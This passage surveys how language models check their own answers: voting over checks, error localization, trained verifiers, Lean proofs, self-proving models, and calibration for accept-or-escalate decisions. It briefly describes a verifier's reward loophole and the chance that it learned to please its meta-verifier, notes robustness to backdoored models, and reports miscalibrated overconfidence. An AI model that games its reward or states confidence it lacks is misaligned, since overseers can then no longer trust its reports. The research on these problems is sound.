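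Data from *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* show a similar pattern in eight open-weight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, tested on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. A single check accepted 66.9% of correct answers and 31.7% of wrong ones. If nine checks with these rates were independent, a majority of them would accept about 86% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones. In fact, a majority of nine accepted 69.9% of correct answers and 29.8% of wrong ones, barely better than one check.

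Changing the voting rule reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Accepting an answer only if it passed all nine checks cut false acceptance to 5.4%, but also cut true acceptance to 30.9%.

### Can models find where they went wrong?

To correct a solution, a model has to detect that something is wrong, find the error and replace it with something better. *AhaPro* (2026) points out that the last step can fail either because the model finds no better answer or because it finds one but doesn't adopt it.

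According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models were poor at locating their own errors but could often correct them once told where they were. The newer paper's method makes errors easier to locate by having the model write its solution one step at a time. The model then names the first faulty step, and the program discards that step and everything after it before having the model continue.

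In tests on solutions known to be wrong, this left an error-free starting point in about 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when the model wrote its solution as continuous text. Restarting from an error-free point made a correct answer two to four times as likely. The percentages depend on how the paper identified the true first error, which it did using three stronger models. All three agreed only 51% of the time, and they may have missed errors.

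The models located errors well, but the whole procedure was still unreliable. When the models also had to decide which solutions needed correcting, they spoiled 10.9% of the right answers and fixed only 6.2% of the wrong ones. The paper therefore added a safeguard that restores the first answer unless the model ends by accepting its solution. With this safeguard, the procedure generally fixed more answers than it spoiled.

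Stronger models may not be better at correcting the errors they still make. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. This may be because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to correct.

### Rechecks that rarely change anything

Reasoning models also check their work while they solve a problem. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps in solutions by four open-weight reasoning models. Around a third or more of the steps commented on the model's own reasoning, for example by questioning an approach or returning to an earlier result. About 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

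That figure alone doesn't show that models are bad at finding errors. If 90% of intermediate results are right, a perfect checker would also confirm 90% of them. A better measure would be the share of wrong results that the model corrects when it rechecks them, but that share is not reported. The share of useful rechecks also depends on the problems. In a separate collection of about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, roughly 30% found or corrected an error.

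Long and colleagues measured the value of the rechecks more directly by removing them. Whenever a model began one, they inserted a sentence telling it that no further checking was needed. This shortened the solutions by 11–13% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The rechecks were therefore useful overall, even though most changed nothing.

They then suppressed a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. This shortened solutions by about 8–9%. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two of the three models tested and fell by 0.9 points for the third.

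*First Try Matters* (2025) studies what happens after a model first reaches a candidate answer. According to figures that Long and colleagues quote from it, stopping Qwen3-8B at that point shortened its solutions by 30% and lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The paper also found that models reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones.

### When self-checking works

These failures don't show that self-checking must fail, because another prompt or model might succeed. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld, one of the tasks that Stechly and colleagues had used. The model solved 49.8% of the problems on its first attempt. After up to ten rounds of checking and revising its own plans, it solved 85.5%, or 89.3% when it took a majority vote over five checks in each round.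 With an external checker, it solved 91.5%.

The best prompts led the model through each action in the plan. The model had to state the conditions for the action, check whether they held, and work out where the blocks would be afterwards. The table shows the results as the researchers removed parts of the prompt. It covers a set of larger problems, where 55–56% of first plans were correct.

| Instructions for the check | Correct plans after ten rounds |
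|---|---|
| The rules of the task and the procedure for each action | 79.5% |
| The procedure without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only a request to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only a request to verify the plan | 57.5% |

Someone who tried only the last prompt would have concluded that self-checking was almost useless on this task. The negative results of Huang and colleagues and of Stechly and colleagues therefore apply to the models and prompts they tested. The model matters too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

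Bohnet and colleagues did not compare their method with a majority vote over plans using the same amount of computation. Such a vote would probably not have produced the same gain, since a vote over 15 plans raised GPT-4's score only from 40% to 42% in the earlier study.

Voting over checks helped here, unlike in the tests with nine checks. This suggests that more of the verifier's mistakes were occasional slips. Most of the remaining mistakes were false acceptances. On the larger problems, the method without voting reached 79.5%, while an external checker reached 92.7%.

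The method suits Blocksworld because the rules are explicit and the model can check a plan by applying them one action at a time. It suits satisfiability problems, where Stav and colleagues found their largest gains, for the same reason. It only partly suits the dosing question, because a careful prompt could help the model catch a multiplication mistake but not a wrongly recalled dose per kilogram.

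## Ways to make the check stronger

When a model keeps accepting its own mistakes, the simplest remedy is to query it more. Stronger remedies use something outside the model, such as other models, expert grading or a program that tests answers by fixed rules. These take more work to set up, and some require access to a model's weights.

### More checks and direct comparisons

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used only queries to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Their method has three steps:

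1. The program samples 200 candidate answers at a high temperature.
2. The model checks each candidate 50 times. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors and gives a verdict. The candidate's score is the share of favourable verdicts.
3. If the three best candidates score within 5% of each other and disagree about the answer, the model compares them in pairs. It finds the points where two solutions diverge and decides which is right at each one. The program repeats every comparison 100 times and returns the candidate that wins the most pairings.

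The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions.

| Questions | Single answer | Vote over 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
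| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

On MATH, the checks alone did slightly worse than the vote. The three best candidates had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores barely separated them. The method beat the vote only with the comparisons. The main results come from single runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

The method used far more computation than a vote over 200 samples, but voting over more samples would not have matched it. With 1,000 samples, voting solved 3, 460, 120 and 73 questions, almost the same as before. Unlike a vote, a check can select a rare answer. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 samples reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 answered 1. The checks scored 601 at 98% and the most common answer at no more than 36%.

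Zhao and colleagues found that selection became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, even though more candidates also give the verifier more wrong answers to accept by mistake. They measured this on questions that had at least one correct candidate and that the vote had not already got right. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also rigorous, and therefore easier to verify.

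Each candidate check uses about 13,000 tokens, so the 10,000 checks for one AIME question would cost about \$650. Dropping weak candidates after ten checks lowers this to about \$200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier lowers it to \$12. But much of the benefit is lost with Flash. With it, the method solved 456 of the MATH questions, fewer than the vote, and 119 on LiveBench Math, one more than the vote.

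The checker's instructions also matter. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases from their experiments and asked other models to check the answers, giving them only a short description of the task. GPT-4o accepted 69% of the wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.5%, while o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, accepted 31%. Shown two answers side by side, GPT-4o did no better than guessing.

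Direct comparisons don't help with missing knowledge either. A dosing model that has learned an incorrect dose of 15 mg per kilogram will probably prefer 270 mg to the correct 180 mg every time.

### Several imperfect verifiers

Lu and colleagues found that models from different families accept fewer of each other's mistakes, so another option is to have several models check each answer. Averaging their scores is the simplest way to combine them, but poor verifiers can make the average less reliable. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, which weights each verifier by its estimated reliability. The study used 33 open-weight verifiers, some of them language models prompted as judges and the rest reward models, which are trained to give answers a numerical score.

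Weaver converts every score into an acceptance or a rejection and discards the least useful verifiers. Suppose a share $a$ of the candidates is correct, and verifier $i$ has a true acceptance rate of $t_i$ and a false acceptance rate of $f_i$. If the verifiers make their mistakes independently, the odds that a candidate is correct are

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\ \times\prod_{i\ \text{accepts}}\frac{t_i}{f_i}\ \times\prod_{i\ \text{rejects}}\frac{1-t_i}{1-f_i}$$

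Suppose half of the candidates are correct. Verifier A accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and verifier B accepts 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. If A accepts an answer and B rejects it, an unweighted vote is tied. Weighting each verdict by its likelihood ratio gives odds of $1\times3\times0.5=1.5$, or a 60% chance that the answer is right.

The difficulty is finding $t_i$ and $f_i$ without labelled answers. Weaver estimates them from how often the verifiers agree:

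$$P(i\text{ accepts})=a\,t_i+(1-a)f_i$$

$$P(i\text{ and }j\text{ accept})=a\,t_i t_j+(1-a)f_i f_j$$

Anyone can count the acceptances on the left without knowing which answers are right, and a few labelled questions give a rough value for $a$. Three verifiers give six equations for their six unknown rates. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which the verifiers accept wrong answers more often than right ones, so the method has to assume that most of them are better than chance.

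Weaver also assumes that verifiers agree only because they can tell which answers are correct. If two verifiers learned the same mistake and accept the same wrong answers, Weaver treats their agreement as a sign that both are reliable. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

In tests on four benchmarks, Weaver chose from 100 answers per question generated by Llama 3.3 70B. On average, a single answer was right 68.4% of the time, a majority vote 72.2% and Weaver's choice 87.7%. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave only 69.1%. One variant of Weaver groups questions by difficulty, measured by the share of correct answers to each question, which a user without labels wouldn't know.

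Running all 33 of Weaver's verifiers on 100 candidate answers takes 3,300 checks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a small, 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by 99.97%. They trained and tested it on different parts of the same benchmarks, so it would probably need retraining for new kinds of questions.

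### Training a verifier with reference solutions

A user who has a verifier's weights can train it to find mistakes. Training on answers labelled right or wrong can improve its verdicts, but doesn't teach it to locate the mistake. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use reference solutions to supply that information, because a model that overlooks a mistake can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution.

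They use the same model in two roles. The "teacher" sees the problem, the solver's attempt and the reference solution, while the "student" sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and a criticism, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also receives a reward for a correct verdict. If $x$ is the problem, $y$ the attempt and $y^*$ the reference, the quantity to minimise is

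$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(V_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\|\,V^*(\cdot\mid x,y,y^*)\big)\right]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}(\theta)$$

where $V_\theta$ is the student, $V^*$ is the teacher, and $D$ measures how far apart their probabilities are. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the verdict reward. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

In the tests, Qwen3-8B revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds using the verifier's criticisms. On maths problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts but less than a fifth of the time, its accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, solved 17.8% of them without a verifier. The trained verifier helped more on the hardest science questions, where accuracy was 1.5% without checking, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0%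 with the trained one.

Simpler training did not work as well. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped a little, and training the student on criticisms written by the teacher did not help at all. Wu and Raghunathan think the teacher's criticisms did not help because the student has to continue its own text when it is used, and that text soon differs from anything the teacher wrote.

The improvement came partly from better criticisms. A separate experiment replaced the verifier's verdicts with perfect ones and varied only the feedback. Criticisms from the untrained model raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a message that only reported an error, and criticisms from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

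This method doesn't require the solver's weights, and the verifier can be smaller than the solver. A trained verifier with 4 billion parameters did almost as well as the one with 8 billion (26.4% against 27.4%). But the student can only learn to find faults that it could detect without the reference.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its verifier on expert grades instead. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier's reward depended on how close its grade $s'$ came to the expert's grade $s$:

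$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

This reward has a loophole. If an expert gave a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by also giving it 0, even if it criticised a step that was correct and missed the real fault. To close it, experts also graded the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. The verifier's full reward became

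$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reply has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier produced these quality scores as well as the training reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to please it.

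Before special training, the solver tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it both for proving the theorem (with a weight of 0.76) and for assessing its proof accurately (0.24). A worthless proof earns nothing if the solver rates it as perfect, but 0.24 if the solver rates it as a failure and correctly explains why. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full reward of 1.

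As the proofs improved, experts found it harder to spot their errors. In the last two rounds of training, the models did all the grading. The verifier examined each proof many times, and repeated meta-verification checked every fault it reported. A proof got a low grade if meta-verification confirmed enough of the most critical reports, and a 1 if it confirmed no reported fault. The process set unclear cases aside.

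For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. According to expert graders, it fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

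All the fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks. A user has more reason to care how often a wrong proof also passes them all. The three contests in the main test can't show this, because the model fully solved 20 of their 24 problems, leaving only four possible examples.

Self-checks can also select training data without expert grades. In Lee and Liang's *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model keeps only the solutions that pass all of its own checks, up to 15 per solution, and trains on them. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 10.0 and 6.7 points on two maths competitions. Training on unfiltered solutions to coding problems made the model worse.

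### Running the calculation

An external checker follows fixed rules, so it does not share the solver's tendencies. For computer programs, the usual external checker is a test suite. It can miss errors that no test covers, as in Stroebl and colleagues' example of a program that wrongly rounded decimals. For calculations, a model can translate a solution into a short program for an interpreter to run.

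Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use a program's output to weight a vote among sampled answers. A sample counts as verified if its answer matches the output. Each verified sample gets $\omega$ votes, and each of the others gets one. Suppose five samples give \$96 as the original price of the discounted coat and three give the correct \$100. If only the three correct samples are verified and $\omega$ is 2, \$100 wins by six votes to five.

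Liao and colleagues then train the solver on the winning answers. Training on an ordinary majority vote can reinforce a common mistake, making it even more common in the next vote. On AIME problems, training a small maths model on the ordinary vote raised its accuracy from 7.7% to 15.8%, and weighting the vote with the program checks raised it to 20.8%. On the easier MATH-500, the weighting added only 1.6 points. The training requires access to the solver's weights, but a user could take the weighted vote with only queries and an interpreter.

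The interpreter catches arithmetic errors but not a wrong method. If the model tries to reverse a 20% discount by adding 20%, it may write a program that multiplies 80 by 1.2, and the interpreter will return the same wrong answer, \$96.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof assistants such as Lean provide a much stricter check. A Lean user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that users need to trust the kernel but not the proof. An unreliable model can therefore write the proof, because the kernel will reject it if any step fails.

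The kernel could contain a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that versions of it exist in several programming languages and are unlikely to share the same bug. The article describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

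The kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question people wanted answered. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) argues that when a model writes both the statement and the proof, the statement becomes the weak point.

Checking that a proposed answer works may not show that the answer is complete. Yin describes this as the difference between correctness and completeness. Suppose someone asks for all the numbers whose square is 4, and a model answers 2 with a formal proof that $2^2=4$. The kernel accepts the proof, even though the answer is missing −2. The statement to prove should have been that a number's square is 4 if and only if the number is 2, which has no proof because it is false.

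Yin's paper is mainly conceptual, but two recent proofs by OpenAI's models show that the problem is real. In September 2026, the company released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the code and the paper contained different proofs. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but that doesn't confirm the argument in the paper, which is the version people read.

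The other example concerns Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. After the Lean code came out, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes this form unless the solver also proves further properties. If Woit is right, the kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the proven result is weaker than the one OpenAI announced.

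Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually much shorter than the proof.

### The withdrawn manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the error also broke. The company revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

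Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's repository of AI mathematics have Lean proofs, by the repository's own count, and that OpenAI acknowledges some of the others may contain errors.

We can't conclude that Lean would have caught the sign error, because the news reports don't mention whether the three manuscripts had Lean code. This is true of Infobae's report on the withdrawal, Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. If the manuscripts had no Lean code, the case shows only that unchecked proofs can be wrong. If they did, the code must have proved something other than what the papers argued, since the kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Hansen's team found this kind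 of mismatch.

The case shows that errors can spread through papers that build on each other. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that this was no surprise, and that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. A reviewer who samples such a collection should treat dependent papers as one unit, because the same mistake can invalidate all of them.

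### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed checking program that the answer is correct. The program may query the model several times before accepting or rejecting the answer, and it uses only the model's replies, so it needs only black-box access.

Their example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Suppose the numbers are 84 and 30, and the model answers 6. A checker can confirm that 6 divides both numbers. To show that no larger number does, the model can supply two more integers, −1 and 3, for which

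$$84\times(-1)+30\times3=6$$

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so it can't be larger than 6.

The checking program has to be sound. For every question $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every model $P$, it must satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{the program accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P]\le s$$

where $s$ is a small number called the soundness error. A person proves this by analysing the program, so the guarantee does not depend on how the model was trained or which questions it has seen. It would hold even if the model had a planted backdoor and much more computing power than the checker.

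Soundness limits the chance that the program accepts a wrong answer to a particular question, which the hospital's certificate does not do. Repeating the check also works better than repeating a self-check. If $s$ is one half and the program draws new random numbers each time, a wrong answer has at most a $1/1024$ chance of passing ten checks.

Soundness does not guarantee that the model can prove its correct answers, so a user can't conclude that an answer is wrong because the checker rejects it. Amit and colleagues separately measure how often the model convinces the checker on random questions. Their small model gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time before it learned to write proofs. After training on examples of successful proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Adding intermediate steps to the examples raised the share it proved to 96.7%.

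The method requires an exact definition of the correct answer and a sound program for checking it, which limits it to formal tasks. It is most useful when checking a proof takes much less work than finding the answer. Training the model requires access to its weights, but afterwards anyone with the checking program can verify its answers.

### Practising when nothing can check the answer

When a user has a hard problem and no good verifier, *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) has the model practise on easier problems that it can check. The paper tests this on competitive programming by adding two small sets of trainable weights to Qwen3-8B. One set makes the model a proposer, which writes practice problems related to the hard problem, and the other makes it a solver.

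For each practice problem, the proposer first drafts the problem together with a program that solves it. It then rewrites the problem statement and creates test inputs to fit what the program actually does. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct outputs. The solver has to write its own program and earns a reward if it passes all the tests. If the solver succeeds in a share $r$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

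$$1-2\left|r-\tfrac12\right|$$

The proposer's reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, but only 0.2 when it succeeds 90% of the time. The proposer therefore learns to write problems at the edge of the solver's ability. After enough rounds, the solver attempts the original problem.

Yoshiyama and colleagues used problems that the original model solved at least once in 512 attempts, but in fewer than 70% of attempts. Practice raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points with no verifier to filter them. The method did not help when the original model almost never found the correct answer.

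Self-play makes the solver better without checking its final answer. The user gets a solution that is more likely to be right, but no new evidence about that solution. The method also requires access to the model's weights, a new round of training for every target problem, and an environment, such as an interpreter, that can check the practice problems.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the task and on what the user can access. The last column lists what each method needs besides queries to the solver.

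| Task | Method | Needs more than queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers where the right one appears but loses the vote | Repeated checks and direct comparisons | No, but it takes thousands of calls |
| Short answers, with several other models available | Weaver | Yes: other verifiers and a few labelled questions |
| Long solutions, with reference solutions for training | Self-trained verification | Yes: the verifier's weights |
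| Written proofs, with experts to grade examples | A verifier and meta-verifier, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Yes: a model's weights and expert grades |
| Calculations | A vote weighted by running code | Yes: an interpreter |
| Theorems | A formal proof in Lean | Yes: the proof checker and a person who can read the statement |
| Formal tasks whose answers have short proofs | A self-proving model | Yes: the checking program, and the solver's weights for training |
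| Hard programming problems without good tests | Test-time self-play | Yes: the solver's weights and an interpreter |
| A dose that depends on a leaflet | Looking up the figure and multiplying | Yes: the leaflet |

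## Turning scores into decisions to accept, abstain or escalate

The hospital still has to decide what to do with each answer, however strong the check is. It can accept the answer and show it to the parent, abstain by giving no answer, or escalate the question to a pharmacist or a second model. A program usually makes this decision by comparing a score with a threshold, so the hospital needs to know what the score means and how many errors the threshold lets through.

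### What 8 successful checks out of 10 mean

If an answer passes 8 of 10 checks, the 80% measures how often the verifier accepts this answer. The chance that the answer is right also depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and on how often the solver is right.

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and each check accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. If the checks are independent, a correct answer has a 19% chance of passing exactly 8 of 10 checks, while a wrong answer has a 23% chance. A score of 8 therefore lowers the probability that the answer is right from 60% to 55%. A score of 9 raises it to 83%, and a score of 10 raises it to 95%. Real checks tend to make the same mistakes, so even a perfect score is usually weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

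### Calibration and ranking

A score $s$ between 0 and 1 is calibrated if, among all the answers that get this score, a share $s$ is correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{score}=s)=s$$

To measure calibration, a tester scores a set of answers whose correctness is known and groups them into bins by score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

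$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{mean score}_b\big|$$

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, applied this to forecasts. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, state a probability for each, and attempt them. Removing problems that were badly stated or already solved left 87.

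| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, which is very poor. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for solved, 0 for not), was 0.351. Stating 50% every time would have given a better score of 0.25, and stating 10% every time about 0.09.

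The forecasts were still useful for ranking. Their AUROC for separating solved from unsolved problems was 0.714, where guessing would give 0.5. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could sensibly start with the highest-rated problems without taking the stated probabilities literally.

Recalibration can correct the probabilities, but it can't improve the ranking. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, uses Platt scaling, which fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ on labelled answers and replaces each score $s$ with

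$$\hat s=\sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Recalibration preserves the order of the scores as long as $a$ is positive. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it reduced the ECE of the small model Gemma3-1B from 0.687 to 0.030. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.516, about the same as guessing. The recalibrated scores correctly show that the model's answers are unreliable, but they don't help separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

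Calibrated scores let the hospital set a threshold from costs. If a wrong dose costs $L$ and a pharmacist's check costs $c$, the hospital should accept an answer only if its probability of being right is above $1-c/L$. If a wrong dose costs 200 times as much as a check, the threshold is 99.5%. To confirm that accepted answers are that accurate, the hospital would need to check about 600 of them and find no errors.

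### Stated confidence and self-verification scores

The easiest signal to collect is the confidence a model states when asked. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, recorded it in a quiz on reading charts, with 34 questions in three variants each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average stated confidence of 97.8% and an accuracy of 84.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, with an average of 89.3% and an accuracy of 97.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.9% and also had an accuracy of 97.1%. This match doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are calibrated, since a model that always states 97% would match too.

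Newer models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model in a family consistently had the better Brier score, but one of the newest models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the worst score (0.367, against 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). High confidence can be misleading even when the average error is moderate. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an ECE of 0.12, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini's was 0.12.

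A self-verification score might do better because the model judges a specific answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then judged whether its answer was correct. The score was the probability of the token "True", which someone without access to token probabilities could estimate by asking for the judgment repeatedly. A simpler baseline used the probability the model gave to its chosen option, which required no second call.

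On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B's self-verification score had an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.753 for the baseline. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions, the baseline did better (0.742 against 0.667). TinyLlama's self-verification score on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.363, so its wrong answers tended to score higher than its correct ones. Phalod also found that self-verification sometimes improved the ranking while worsening calibration. A hospital therefore has to test the score on its own model and questions.

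### Agreement among samples

Another signal is how much a model's answers to the same question vary. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, both from 2023, established this approach for detecting made-up facts, and later work often uses them as baselines. A program samples perhaps ten more answers at a high temperature, and a small language model judges which of them mean the same thing. Grouping answers by meaning extends the idea of majority voting to free text, where correct answers may be worded differently.

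One simple measure is the share of pairs that disagree. Semantic entropy instead sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. If a share $p_g$ of the answers falls into group $g$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_g p_g\log p_g$$

If eight answers give 180 mg and two give 270 mg, the entropy is 0.50. If all ten agree, it is zero, even if the model gives 270 mg every time because it learned the wrong dose per kilogram.

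In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) investigated how much better such methods could become. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to make the best use of the agreement between samples. The best existing methods already performed nearly as well, so any large improvement probably has to come from information other than this agreement.

### Answers to follow-up questions

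Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, get more information from the same model by asking about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer. Some are about the answer, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", while others are as remote as "Can you create images?" The probability of "yes" to question $j$ becomes a feature $z_j$. They add the model's confidence before and after seeing its answer and, for questions with fixed options, the probability of each option. A logistic regression then learns a weight $\beta_j$ for each feature from labelled answers:

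$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\Big(\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j z_j\Big)$$

They tested the method on nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, hate speech, made-up facts, maths and programming. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Llama 3. The table gives some of the AUROC results. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages.

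| Benchmark and model | Follow-up questions | Agreement among samples | Semantic entropy | Asking only if the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 70B | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3 70B | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
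| CodeContests, GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The gains were very large for Llama on general knowledge and clear for GPT-4o-mini on maths and programming. Simple agreement did slightly better for GPT-4o-mini on general knowledge. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, follow-up questions did not score above 0.62 for any model.

The method can work even when the model's replies are false, because the regression only requires that they vary with correctness. Sam and colleagues found that replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences still gave some useful information.

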